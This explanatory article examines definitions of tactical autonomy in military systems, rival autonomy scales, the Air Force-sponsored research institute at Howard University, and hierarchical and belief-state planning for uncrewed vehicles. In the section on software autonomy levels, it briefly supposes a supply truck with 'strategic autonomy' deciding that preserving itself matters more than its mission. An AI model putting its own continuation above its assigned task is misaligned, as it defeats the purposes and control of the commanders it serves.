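# Tactical autonomy in military systems: definitions, evidence and the limits of delegation

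## What tactical autonomy means

Tactical autonomy is the ability of a machine, or a group of machines, to choose its own short-term actions within limits that people set, while people control the longer-term plan. The US Air Force formally defined the term in 2022, when it announced a new research centre on the subject. The Department of Defense's *Air Force, DOD Plan New University Affiliated Research Center* (2022) attributes the wording to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The definition covers autonomous systems "acting with delegated and bounded authority of humans", whose work supports "tactical, short-term actions associated with a longer-term strategic vision". The laboratory's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC)* (2022), a briefing for prospective bidders that August, repeated the definition unchanged.

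For example, an uncrewed truck might be carrying water and batteries to an outpost while an operator at a command post follows it over a radio link. Halfway there, the link fails, perhaps because a hill blocks the signal or an enemy is jamming it. A few minutes later, the truck's camera shows that the bridge ahead has lost its middle span. The truck needs another route, but nobody can send it one.

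### The definition, phrase by phrase

An autonomous system differs from an automated one. An automated truck follows steps that an engineer fixed in advance. If it loses signal, for example, it stops, waits ten minutes and drives back along the same track. That may well be the right rule, and a tester can check it completely. An autonomous truck has the goal of delivering its load and chooses among actions that nobody listed beforehand. It can compare a nearby ford with a road along the ridge, and change its choice if the ford turns out to be deep.

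In practice, the line between automatic and autonomous systems is blurry. Route-finding software also follows rules that engineers wrote, and two identical trucks with identical data may take the same road every time. Hagos and Rawat (2022), in *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Tactical Autonomy*, hold that a system can be autonomous and still deterministic, meaning that the same internal state and the same surroundings always produce the same action. How much choice the machine has left after people have given it instructions is therefore a better test of autonomy than unpredictability.

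"Delegated" authority must come from somebody who holds it. In a military unit that is a commander, who may let a subordinate or a machine decide some matter but remains responsible for the result. The truck has permission to pick a road, and the commander can withdraw that permission. But the 2022 definition refers only to "humans", and several of them shape the choice at the bridge: the commander who ordered the delivery, the operator who entered the route, and the engineer who decided, perhaps years earlier, what depth of water the software should treat as passable. The definition does not settle which of them delegated what, and this matters a good deal if the truck floods its motor in the ford.

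"Bounded" means that the authority has limits of place, time, target, force and risk. The truck's orders might require it to stay west of a river, keep out of a village and turn back if it cannot arrive before dark. Some limits are easy to enforce because software can compare the truck's position with a line on a map, although jamming can corrupt the position data. Others depend on the machine's perception. The truck can follow an order to stay away from civilians only to the extent that its sensors and software can detect them.

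"Tactical" refers to the lowest of three levels into which armed forces sort their decisions. The strategic level deals with the aims of a war and the resources that a country commits to it. The operational level deals with campaigns: which battles to fight, in what order and with which forces. The tactical level deals with the single engagement or task, such as this delivery. (Hagos and Rawat also describe a scale from software research on which "operational" autonomy sits below tactical autonomy, the reverse of the military order.)

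"Short-term" has no fixed duration. For the truck it means the next minutes or hours, and for software that defends a computer network it may mean a fraction of a second. Consequences are probably a better guide than duration to whether a decision is tactical. The truck's choice between the ford and the ridge does not change the campaign. But driving across an international border to save ten minutes is a decision for a much higher level, however quickly the truck makes it. A commander therefore needs to set limits that cover small actions with large effects.

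The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, which grew out of the 2022 announcement, has since shortened the definition. Its version keeps the delegated and bounded authority of humans but drops the words that limited the systems to the tactical level, so they act simply "in support of a strategic vision". Read literally, this would include a program that planned an entire campaign, provided that someone had delegated the planning and set limits on it. The institute may not intend so broad a reading, since its stated interests are mostly tactical tasks.

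That leaves the "longer-term strategic vision", which supplies the standard for calling one short-term action better than another. Some invented figures show why the truck needs it. Suppose that the ridge road always takes 40 minutes. The ford takes 25, but there is one chance in five that the water is too deep, in which case the truck must turn back and loses an hour. The average time by the ford is

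25 + 0.2 × 60 = 37 minutes,

so a machine that minimises average time will choose the ford. Now suppose that the outpost's radios will go dead in an hour and that the outpost must warn of an attack. The ridge road gets the batteries there in time on every trip, while the ford fails on one trip in five. The ridge road is now the better choice, and nothing in the truck's map or camera could have revealed that. A person had to put the purpose of the delivery into the order, which is the job of what soldiers call commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation must achieve and why.

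Hagos and Rawat point to a general mathematical framework for choices of this kind, the partially observable Markov decision process. The machine cannot observe the true state directly (here, the depth of the ford), so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities as sensor data arrive. It then looks for the course of action with the highest expected reward. The long-term plan enters the calculation through the reward, a number that people assign to outcomes. Exact solutions quickly become impractical to compute, a difficulty that Hagos and Rawat think earlier work had not adequately addressed.

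### In, on and out of the loop

Other terms describe the person's role while the machine acts. The "loop" is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action, so the truck proposes the ridge road and waits for approval. A human on the loop can watch the machine and stop it, so the truck sets off along the ridge unless the operator objects. A human out of the loop can neither approve the machine's actions nor watch and stop them.

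When the radio fails, a truck that needs approval for every change of route has to wait at the broken bridge until the link returns. A truck under supervision can keep going, but its supervisor can no longer see it or stop it. The operator has moved from on the loop to out of the loop without anyone deciding that this should happen. The labels therefore describe a situation at a given moment better than they describe a machine, and the commander has to decide in advance how much authority the truck keeps when it loses contact. It might keep all of it, or only enough to return to the last place where the radio worked.

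A system can also operate with no human in the loop and still be under human authority. A truck that nobody can contact, but that may choose only between two surveyed roads, has less discretion than a supervised truck that may drive anywhere in a province. People's ability to intervene can vary separately from the limits they set, and much confusion about "full autonomy" comes from treating the two as one thing.

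Lost communications are a major reason for wanting such machines. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's *Advances in AI-Enabled Tactical Autonomy*, the programme of a symposium that the institute ran with the Air Force Research Laboratory in April 2026, lists "communication-denied environments" among the conditions that uncrewed aircraft must cope with. It describes true tactical autonomy as "the ability to sense, reason, decide, and act robustly under uncertainty". This describes what a machine can do, without mentioning anyone who delegates, whereas the 2022 definition concerns what a machine is permitted to do. A machine can have the capability without the permission, or the reverse; a truck, for example, may be able to navigate a village that its orders forbid it to enter.

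### Navigation, logistics, networks and weapons

The 2022 definition does not mention weapons, although public argument about military autonomy is mostly about them. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy lists a wider set of interests: awareness of events across several domains of war, lighter mental workload, protection of forces, cyber defence, logistics, and movement. *Building the UARC*, an article on Howard University's news site, The Dig, describes the cyber work as autonomous monitoring and mitigation of threats. The definition fits this work. For example, a program on an air base's network might have authority from the security officer to cut off an infected laptop within a second, but not to shut down the control tower.

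Officials have also used the term loosely. When Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, presented the new centre, he gave examples of machines that spot threats to troops, help technical crews do maintenance more safely, or give commanders the best information for life-and-death decisions, according to the Department of Defense's *Howard University Will Be Lead Institution for New Research Center* (2023). Software that only informs a commander is a decision support system. It may choose on its own where to point a sensor, but the commander still makes the life-and-death decision.

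The term also covers combat. Wertz (2026), in *AIR*, describes a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which is developing "tactical autonomy" for groups of aircraft that fight beyond visual range. Its engineers will test the software on crewed F-16 fighters before moving it to an uncrewed combat aircraft. In October 2026 Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported that a fighter pilot had given high-level directives to an uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. Like the truck's operator, the pilot sets the task and leaves the details to the machine. A machine that may also choose targets needs much stricter limits on targets and force, and governments have written separate rules for it.

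### Why the Air Force wanted the research

In June 2022, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, gave a strategic reason for research into tactical autonomy. He said China was modernising its forces and autonomy was appearing in almost every conflict, and the Department of Defense quotes him as adding that "we need to be at the front edge of that". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Start Tactical Autonomy Research Partnership With HBCUs* reports that he cited Ukraine, where both sides were flying large numbers of drones. None of the Pentagon's existing university centres specialised in the subject.

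The Air Force Research Laboratory's call for proposals, *Broad Agency Announcement for a HBCU led Tactical Autonomy University Affiliated Research* (2022), names three technical obstacles to the use of autonomous systems: trust in mission autonomy, collaboration between platforms, and human-machine teaming.

Trust is a problem because military uses demand strong assurance, while common machine-learning methods are unpredictable and have no mathematical guarantee of correct behaviour. An engineer can verify the rule "stop when the signal fails", but cannot verify in the same way that a learned image classifier will recognise every washed-out bridge. In its call for proposals, the Air Force Research Laboratory describes trust as having three parts: operators form a mental model of what the system will do, the system behaves accordingly, and the operators are willing to make themselves vulnerable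 to its actions. The call also raises the possibility of machines that reason ethically, if one assumes that they are capable of moral agency. The definition does not depend on that assumption, because responsibility stays with the person who delegates.

Collaboration between platforms requires vehicles and aircraft, often from different makers and generations, to work together. If a drone detects that a ford has flooded, a truck should be able to use that information. This requires common data formats and some agreement on which machine's estimate to use when they differ. The call for proposals describes many of the systems-engineering problems involved as open.

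Human-machine teaming works poorly when the machine is not good enough to operate without constant intervention. Having to step in removes most of the benefit for the operator and creates new problems over who has control at a given moment. Commanders will not widen a machine's authority until they trust it, but keeping it tightly restricted gives them little evidence of how it would behave with more authority.

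Progress since then looks real but incomplete. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) still lists trust and explainability (a system's ability to show people why it acted as it did) among the significant challenges. The organisers of the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's 2026 symposium described a "persistent gap" between results in simulation or the laboratory and systems fit for field use.

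### The research institute at Howard University

The Air Force reserved the competition for historically Black colleges and universities, which were receiving less than 0.05 percent of the Defense Department's research money, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The competition drew four offers, reported bdpatoday, a periodical for Black technology professionals. In January 2023 the department chose Howard University in Washington to lead eight other universities in the new Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy. The institute was the fifteenth "university affiliated research center" and the first sponsored by the Air Force. Such a centre is a non-profit organisation with a long-term tie to the military, and it earns its funding project by project.

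The Department of Defense gave the funding as $12 million a year for five years, whereas The Dig reports $18 million a year. The higher figure is the contract's $90 million ceiling divided by five, but the government is not obliged to order that much. The first order was for just under $3 million.

Most research topics come from Air Force scientists. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Howard University selected to lead 15th University Affiliated Research Center* (2023) explains that Howard shows the topics to the member universities, which submit proposals, and that laboratory staff help select among them. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy had more than 25 active projects by its second year, according to its *Capabilities brief* (2025). The institute's short public list of papers includes work on explaining the behaviour of drones and on a network gateway for them, along with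 studies of brain-wave recordings whose link to tactical autonomy is hard to see.

The programme aimed to lift a member university into R1, the top American category for research activity, within five years. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's *Year in Review 2025* (2025) records that Howard reached R1 in early 2025, but the rating reflects the whole university's research, and how much the institute contributed is uncertain. In October 2025, a new autonomy laboratory opened at Norfolk State University, also a member. The institute held its latest annual meeting there on 28 and 29 September 2026, according to the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's *2026 RITA Annual Meeting* (2026). Work under the current contract is due to end on 31 January 2028, and the Air Force's terms provide for recertification every five years if the centre still meets the requirements.

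## Competing definitions and scales of autonomy

Researchers and officers use "tactical autonomy" to mean several things. The Air Force defined it in 2022 as limited authority that people give a machine over short-term actions. In 2024 Hagos and colleagues, who work at the university that leads the Air Force's research centre, defined it as the ability of autonomous systems to make decisions and act in real time in dynamic, complex surroundings. Their definition does not include delegation, but they probably assume it, since they leave the overall mission and the high-level decisions to human operators.

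The words "real time" also exclude some machines that the 2022 definition would include. A program that spends an hour calculating which trucks should carry fuel tomorrow may have delegated authority and firm limits, but it does not decide in real time. Later in the same paper, Hagos and colleagues describe tactical autonomy as individual units or teams acting independently within a specific mission. Under that description, a platoon that has lost contact with its battalion would have tactical autonomy whether or not it used machines.

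Visser (2026), an Australian officer, mainly uses this human sense in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, applying "operational and tactical autonomy" to decision-makers who have the power to act on a commander's intent. Visser uses "delegated autonomy" for cases where a machine follows set directions and rules because no further input is coming. This is close to what the US Air Force calls tactical autonomy.

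One of Visser's invented scenarios shows how easily the two senses could be confused. Two F-35 pilots lose contact with headquarters on their way to strike a hardened facility. They weigh fuel, threats and the risk of collateral damage, and decide to carry on by a different approach. The cruise missiles they release then adjust their own routes and aim points. The pilots exercise tactical autonomy in Visser's sense and the missiles in the Air Force's, so an after-action report that praised the mission's "tactical autonomy" could be referring to either.

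The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's current definition no longer mentions short-term tactical actions. It differs from the other definitions mainly in how it treats planning software. One paper the institute lists for 2026 is about AI agents that work out strategies in wargames, which fits the wider current definition better than the old one. The table applies each definition to three cases.

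| Definition | A truck that picks its own detour within its orders | A program with authority to plan a campaign | Pilots who carry on after losing contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 2022 | Yes | No, a campaign is not tactical | No, they are not machines |
| Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, current | Yes | Yes | No, they are not machines |
| Hagos and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No, this is strategic | Yes, if a "team" can be all human |
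| Visser, 2026 | "Delegated" autonomy | "Delegated" autonomy | Yes |

### Automatic, automated and autonomous

In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) define an autonomous system minimally, as a machine that, once activated, performs some task or function on its own. This definition is broad enough to include a washing machine. They add that no definition is generally accepted.

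The Australian defence scientist Michael Pilling (2015) gives a much stricter definition in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*. He reserves "autonomous" for systems that encounter situations, and may produce solutions, that their designers did not foresee. He calls a simple traffic light "automatic" because it has few inputs and a fixed response to each. An autopilot is an "automation". It handles far more data, but its designers know what every input means, and it hands control back to the pilot when something happens that they did not expect.

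Few machines meet this standard. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, which directs pilots away from other aircraft, counts only as automation because engineers can work out its responses at design time. Pilling openly finds it convenient to reserve the word "autonomy" for systems that engineers cannot yet build on demand. This makes sense for a research agenda but would be an awkward basis for a contract or a law, because a machine could stop being autonomous without changing, once engineers understood systems of its type.

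Pilling lists eleven other working definitions from the literature. One requires only that a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, while another requires that it can learn or adapt. A 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, concluded that there was "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems". If so, people have to choose where to draw the boundary, and they will choose differently for different purposes.

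### Why "tactical" sometimes ranks above "operational"

In their 2022 survey, Hagos and Rawat rank autonomous software on four levels, which from lowest to highest are strong regulation, operational autonomy, tactical autonomy and strategic autonomy. In military doctrine, by contrast, the tactical level (engagements) is below the operational level (campaigns).

The ranking comes from civilian software research. In *Regulated Autonomy*, a study of factory scheduling, Schumann, Lattner and Timm explain that Timm introduced the levels in 2006 and took them from economics and systems theory. In those fields, operations are the short-term running of an organisation, tactics are its medium-term choices, and strategy sets its long-term aims. A software engineer may therefore use "operational autonomy" to mean freedom over the smallest reactions, while a general may use it to mean freedom over a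 whole campaign.

The levels of autonomy correspond to parts of a common design for software agents, in which a program has beliefs about the world, desires (the outcomes it should bring about) and intentions (the goals it has adopted for now). Under strong regulation, a designer or an outside controller fixes every decision. A program with operational autonomy can refine its plan but cannot change the goal. With tactical autonomy, it can choose among goals based on its desires, and with strategic autonomy, the desires are not fixed either.

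If a supply truck carrying batteries reaches a broken bridge, operational autonomy would let it rearrange the steps of its delivery. Tactical autonomy would let it postpone the delivery and take the batteries to a nearer post that also needs them. Strategic autonomy would let it decide that preserving itself matters more than supplying anyone, which commanders are unlikely to want.

Schumann and colleagues also match each level to the surroundings in which it works well:

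| Level | What the system can observe | Results of an action | Link between decisions | Change in the surroundings | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong regulation | Everything | Certain | None | None | No |
| Operational | Part | Certain | None | None | Yes |
| Tactical | Part | Uncertain | None | Some | Yes |
| Strategic | Part | Uncertain | Each affects the next | Constant | Yes |

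The column on links between decisions is hard to reconcile with military usage. If the truck tries the ford and fails, it loses an hour and has fewer options left, so its decisions are linked. By the table, it therefore needs strategic autonomy to do the job well, yet choosing between a ford and a ridge road is about as tactical as a decision can be. The mathematical framework that Hagos and Rawat recommend for tactical decisions, the partially observable Markov decision process, is itself a method for sequences of linked decisions. The ranking seems to merge the difficulty of the surroundings with the machine's level of authority, even though a machine can face a very hard problem without having any authority over its purpose.

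Schumann and colleagues' experiment using the levels is more helpful because it tested authority that a supervisor could withdraw. They simulated a factory that had to finish 100 jobs. Each workshop's software chose its next job by its own rule, while a manager program tracked the average time that jobs took. When the average rose above a set threshold, the manager program ordered every workshop to do the shortest job first. When the average recovered, the workshops returned to their own rules.

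Over ten runs, jobs moved faster on average than when workshops kept randomly assigned rules throughout, but they took 13.67 percent longer than when every workshop always did the shortest job first. Closer supervision did not reliably help. The average was slightly worse when the manager checked after every job than after every third. The simulated factory had no breakdowns or surprises, so local judgement had little chance to improve results, though it would have more on a battlefield. Still, the result illustrates that delegation has drawbacks, and that the power to take authority back limits the damage without removing it.

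"Strategic autonomy" has another meaning in foreign policy. Hagos and colleagues use it for the ability of a nation or an organisation to make its own choices about broad security goals, which does not require autonomous machines.

### What each scale measures

The best-known scale of autonomy dates from 1978, more than forty years before the Air Force's 2022 definition. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of sharing a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person makes the whole decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or proposes a choice. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ in whether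 it tells the person. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

Level 5 has a human in the loop, and level 6 has a human on the loop. The scale measures who makes a decision and who is told about it, not how difficult the decision is. So a lift that responds to its call button without anyone's approval is at level 7 or above, while a chess program that finds brilliant moves but only suggests them to a player is at level 4 or below.

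The Air Force Research Laboratory's scale for uncrewed aircraft, which Bruce Clough published in 2002, runs from 0 (a remotely piloted vehicle) to 10 (full autonomy). It measures what the aircraft can do, and its upper half concerns groups of aircraft. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, criticise the scale for placing group levels after individual ones, which implies that each aircraft must reach level 4 or 5 on its own before it can join a group. That is unnecessary in a mixed group. For instance, a simple satellite that only relays messages may be essential to a cluster and need hardly any autonomy.

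ALFUS, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for uncrewed systems, describes autonomy along three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people. *Autonomy levels*, a robotics reference page, describes ALFUS as a model for combining several test measures into an autonomy level, not as a test itself.

The combining is where information can get lost. Suppose that an assessor gives each axis a score out of ten. A truck that drives itself along an empty desert road might score 9 for independence, 2 for environment and 1 for mission. A bomb-disposal robot that a technician steers up a cluttered stairwell might score 1, 6 and 5. Both average 4, and a buyer who saw only that number would learn almost nothing about either machine. (The scores are invented, and ALFUS does not prescribe a plain average.)

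Baker and Phillips, whose work the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored, use a six-level scale for a single spacecraft that separates fault handling from mission planning, which other scales combine. At level 0, the only thing the craft can do on its own is switch to a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 2, it predicts risks and suggests remedies but may not act on them. At level 3, it deals with faults without asking but still needs approval for its mission plans. At level 5, it sets and carries out its own missions and reports when asked.

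They regard this whole scale as tactical, because even a fully independent satellite is one asset among many in a war. A separate strategic scale, also from 0 to 5, describes software that helps a commander coordinate all the assets. At strategic level 3 the software draws up complete battle plans for approval, and at level 5 it develops and executes the campaign while the commander monitors it. A force could therefore combine level 5 satellites with level 0 strategic software. Using two scales makes the definitions clearer because it separates a machine's independence from how high in the hierarchy its decisions lie.

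Scales for office software show the same variety. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), recent ones measure how the agent performs tasks, what role the agent plays, or what role the user plays. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In its running example, only the user's involvement changes between levels, while the model, the tools and the user's request stay the same. In this framework, the designer chooses the level of autonomy, which need not rise with the machine's ability.

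### One gun under three schemes

These definitions differ enough to change whether a familiar weapon counts as autonomous. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends warships. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an operator facing too many incoming missiles can switch on an algorithm that targets and shoots at them automatically.

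The Phalanx in this mode is in the upper half of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at level 6 if the crew have time to stop it and at level 7 or above if they do not. Pilling would not call it autonomous, because he classes a system that fires automatically at targets with predetermined characteristics as automatic, or at best as an automation. It arguably has tactical autonomy under the Air Force's 2022 definition, because an operator has delegated the shooting, the gun may fire only at incoming threats, and each engagement lasts seconds.

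The schemes can even rank two machines in opposite orders, so no table could convert one scale into the other. In another of Visser's scenarios, uncrewed MQ-28A Ghost Bat aircraft fly with F-35s against enemy air defences. The Ghost Bats search for radars, classify what they find, and recommend a new formation when an unexpected threat appears. The mission commander reviews the recommendation and sets limits before authorising them to make small manoeuvres, and keeps all decisions about lethal force. For the change of formation, the Ghost Bats are at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, below the Phalanx. By Pilling's standard they are probably above it, because they interpret a much less predictable situation.

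### The objection to levels, and the replies

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that levels focus designers on the machine rather than on how people and machines should work together. Assigning a single number also treats a machine's autonomy as fixed, whereas the division of labour differs between functions and changes during a mission. The board proposed that designers describe who does what at each level of command and each stage of the mission, and which trade-offs they have accepted. It also held that, like soldiers, systems are never fully autonomous.

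The spacecraft scale also shows that autonomy can vary between functions of the same system. A level 3 craft repairs its own faults without permission but needs permission to carry out a mission plan, so a single level covers two different degrees of authority. Similarly, the Ghost Bats can decide on small manoeuvres themselves but not on the use of weapons.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, makes a related criticism in his book *Army of None*. According to *Notes on autonomous agents from The Army of None*, a summary of the book, he finds the Pentagon's talk of levels or a spectrum of autonomy too simple. He treats the type of task, the relationship between the person and the machine, and the sophistication of the machine's decisions as independent of one another. A landmine, for example, needs no human involvement once it has been laid, yet its decision-making is very crude.

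People who still use levels defend them on more modest grounds. Baker and Phillips concede that their levels contain undefined terms and give little help to anyone designing a spacecraft. They intend the levels for explaining spacecraft to lawmakers, officials and the public, as carmakers use the six levels of driving automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that regulators need some idea of how autonomous a system is to decide where it needs oversight and of what kind. But it treats autonomy as one of four properties, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and gives each system a profile instead of a single score.

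The board's objection is strongest against scales that, like Clough's, combine several things in one number, and much weaker against a level assigned to a single function. Pilling, drawing on earlier work by Anthony Finn, separates target-selection autonomy, which is freedom to choose what to attack, from firing autonomy, which is freedom to shoot without asking. A missile that flies to a given area and homes in on a certain type of enemy radar has firing autonomy, but a person has chosen the type of target. Describing it as "level 7 for firing, level 1 for choosing the type of target" is clumsy but fairly precise.

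This precision also has limits. Horowitz points out that a pilot who launches a radar-homing missile cannot control it afterwards, and that the radar it finds may be on the roof of a school. The pilot has chosen only a type of target, leaving the missile to find a particular one. Whether the missile "selects" its target depends on how narrowly a person must specify a target for the choice to count as theirs.

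### Calls for a shared vocabulary

Loose terms have had practical consequences. In October 2026 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without satellite navigation to a robot that decides on its own whom to kill. They attribute part of that year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to a difference between what Anthropic's chief executive meant by "fully autonomous weapons" and what the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems". They advise asking how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. This is also a scale, but it measures only how much discretion the weapon has in selecting and engaging targets.

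Industry wants common terms as well. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) complain that vendors apply "autonomous" to everything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent system, so the government cannot compare the products it is buying. They illustrate a useful distinction with an Army programme for small munitions that circle over an area, track a moving target and strike it. In most plans for using these munitions, a person still selects the target and confirms the attack, which calling them simply "autonomous" would hide.

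Yamada is a vice president at the consultancy Booz Allen and Schaefer at Shield AI, which sells autonomy software. They acknowledge their commercial interest. That interest does not make their complaint about marketing wrong, and rival vendors have some reason to dislike it. It matters more for their proposed remedy, which is for the Pentagon to adopt a common standard for how autonomous systems exchange messages and tasks. They note that suppliers will build their products around whatever standard the Pentagon buys to, so companies already in the business could gain a good deal from the choice.

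Yamada and Schaefer also combine two problems that need different solutions, making systems interoperable and defining autonomy. They fear that Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps systems would be unable to communicate in a crisis over Taiwan, and they cite the USB plug as a model of successful standardisation. A common plug works without any agreement on what a "printer" is, and two drones could likewise exchange data perfectly while their makers disagreed about whether either was autonomous. A technical standard would help the machines work together, but a commander could not learn from it how much a given machine may decide, and they do not propose a definition that would specify this.

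## How a long-term plan becomes short-term machine action

A motor cannot carry out a campaign plan directly, so somebody has to turn "hold the valley until spring" into a supply schedule, the schedule into a delivery, the delivery into a route, and the route into the angle of a wheel for the next twentieth of a second. Armies handle the higher levels of this work by dividing an aim among subordinates, who divide it further. Engineers who design uncrewed vehicles have largely copied this method.

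### A chain of command in software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed one of the most detailed designs of this kind for the Army's experimental ground vehicles. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) describes it as a reference architecture, a template for the parts a vehicle's software should have and the messages that pass between them. It has eight levels, from a single motor to a battalion of 160 or more vehicles. A person or a program can fill a post at any level.

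The same cycle runs at every level. A unit receives a task with a goal and a deadline. Its planner proposes a plan, predicts the result with a model of the world, scores that result, and keeps the plan if its score is the best so far. A plan usually has five to ten steps, and each step becomes a task for a unit one level down. Status reports and sensor data travel up. Meanwhile, a separate program, the executor, compares events with the current plan and corrects small errors without waiting for a new plan.

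The levels differ mainly in how far ahead they plan:

| Level | What it controls | Plans ahead | Replans every | Reacts within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | One motor | 50 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Primitive | Steering and speed | 500 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds |
| Subsystem | Obstacle avoidance | 5 seconds | 500 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
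| Vehicle | One vehicle's tactics | 50 seconds | 5 seconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Section | Several vehicles | 10 minutes | 50 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Platoon | 10 or more vehicles | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Company | 40 or more vehicles | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Battalion | 160 or more vehicles | 24 hours | 2 hours | 20 seconds |

These are suggested values, and a few differ slightly elsewhere in the same document. The layering keeps the computing load manageable because no level has to cover a wide area in fine detail. The steering map reaches 5 metres from the vehicle and shows details of 4 centimetres, while the map for a vehicle's tactics reaches 500 metres and shows details of 4 metres. Both have about 65,000 cells.

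Whether commanders expect contact with the enemy can change many of a vehicle's small choices about its route. The route planner searches a map on which every patch of ground has a penalty. If commanders expect contact, roads and open fields get high penalties and the edges of woods get low ones, so the planner produces a slow, concealed route. If they do not, roads get low penalties and the vehicle drives along them. The same search program handles both cases because only the penalties change, so nobody has to write a rule for each field.

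The design also provides for lost communications. Each vehicle carries copies of the control programs of its section, platoon and company, a "surrogate chain of command" that estimates what its superiors would order if they could reach it. Albus and colleagues state that vehicles out of contact will respect the goals, priorities and rules of engagement that human commanders have set, but this was a design aim that the trials of the time could not confirm. *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Albus, 2002) reports that engineers had more or less fully built the planning software for only the three lowest levels, and the third level plans only five seconds ahead. The vehicles regularly crossed more than a kilometre of woods, fields and rough tracks without help, which was impressive for 2002, but the trials did not show whether the upper levels could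 make sensible tactical decisions.

### Planning with an incomplete picture

A hierarchy settles who plans what, but a planner at any level still has to choose without knowing the true state of the world. The usual mathematical framework is the partially observable Markov decision process that Hagos and Rawat recommend for tactical autonomy. Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, define a version with limits built in. Its parts are:

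- S, the possible states of the world, such as the truck's position together with whether the ford ahead is too deep;
- A, the actions open to the machine;
- O, the observations that its sensors can return;
- T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- Z, the probability of each observation o after the world has moved from s to s′;
- R, the reward for taking an action in a state;
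- C, a list of costs that the designer counts separately from the reward, with Cₖ as the k-th cost;
- ĉ, a list of budgets, with ĉₖ as the most that the machine may spend of cost k;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes rewards and costs count for less the later they come.

The machine's belief, written bₜ(s), is the probability at time t that the true state is s, given the starting belief b₀ and everything the machine has done and observed since. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in each state s′ is proportional to

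Σₛ Z(o | s, a, s′) · T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

Suppose a truck estimates a 20 percent chance that the ford is too deep. Its depth sensor reports "deep" 90 percent of the time when the ford is too deep and 20 percent of the time when it is not. If the sensor reports "deep", the weights are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for too deep and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for passable, so the probability that the ford is too deep rises to 0.18 / 0.34, or about 53 percent. The ford route takes 25 minutes, plus an hour if the crossing fails, so its average time is now about 57 minutes and the 40-minute ridge road has become the faster choice.

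A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every belief. The best policy is the one that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(bₜ, aₜ) | b₀ ]

while keeping, for every cost k,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cₖ(bₜ, aₜ) | b₀ ] ≤ ĉₖ,

where E is the average over everything that might happen.

Finding that policy is very hard because a belief depends on the whole history of actions and observations, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly. One remedy is to remember only the most recent part of the history. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that this also changes which policies count as feasible, so a designer has to check feasibility as well as the loss of reward.

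Hierarchy is another remedy, because it reduces the number of decisions a planner has to search through. Suppose a truck plans 20 steps ahead, with 4 actions and 3 possible observations at each step. The search tree has about 12²⁰ branches, or nearly 4 followed by 21 zeros. If the truck instead chooses among 4 ready-made manoeuvres, such as "follow this track to the next junction", and each lasts 5 steps and ends in one of 3 ways, the tree shrinks to 12⁴, or 20,736 branches. Jamgochian and colleagues tested a planner of this kind on four simulated problems, including two in which a robot had to work out where it was. It clearly beat planners without a hierarchy, but none of the problems included an enemy who reacts.

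### Limits become constraints, and goals become reward

A commander can set limits in this framework in two ways. The simpler is to remove actions from the planner's options. If the truck must stay out of a village, its planner cannot choose a road through it, however much time that would save. The other is to set a budget, such as a maximum number of minutes in view of the enemy, which the planner uses where they bring the most benefit.

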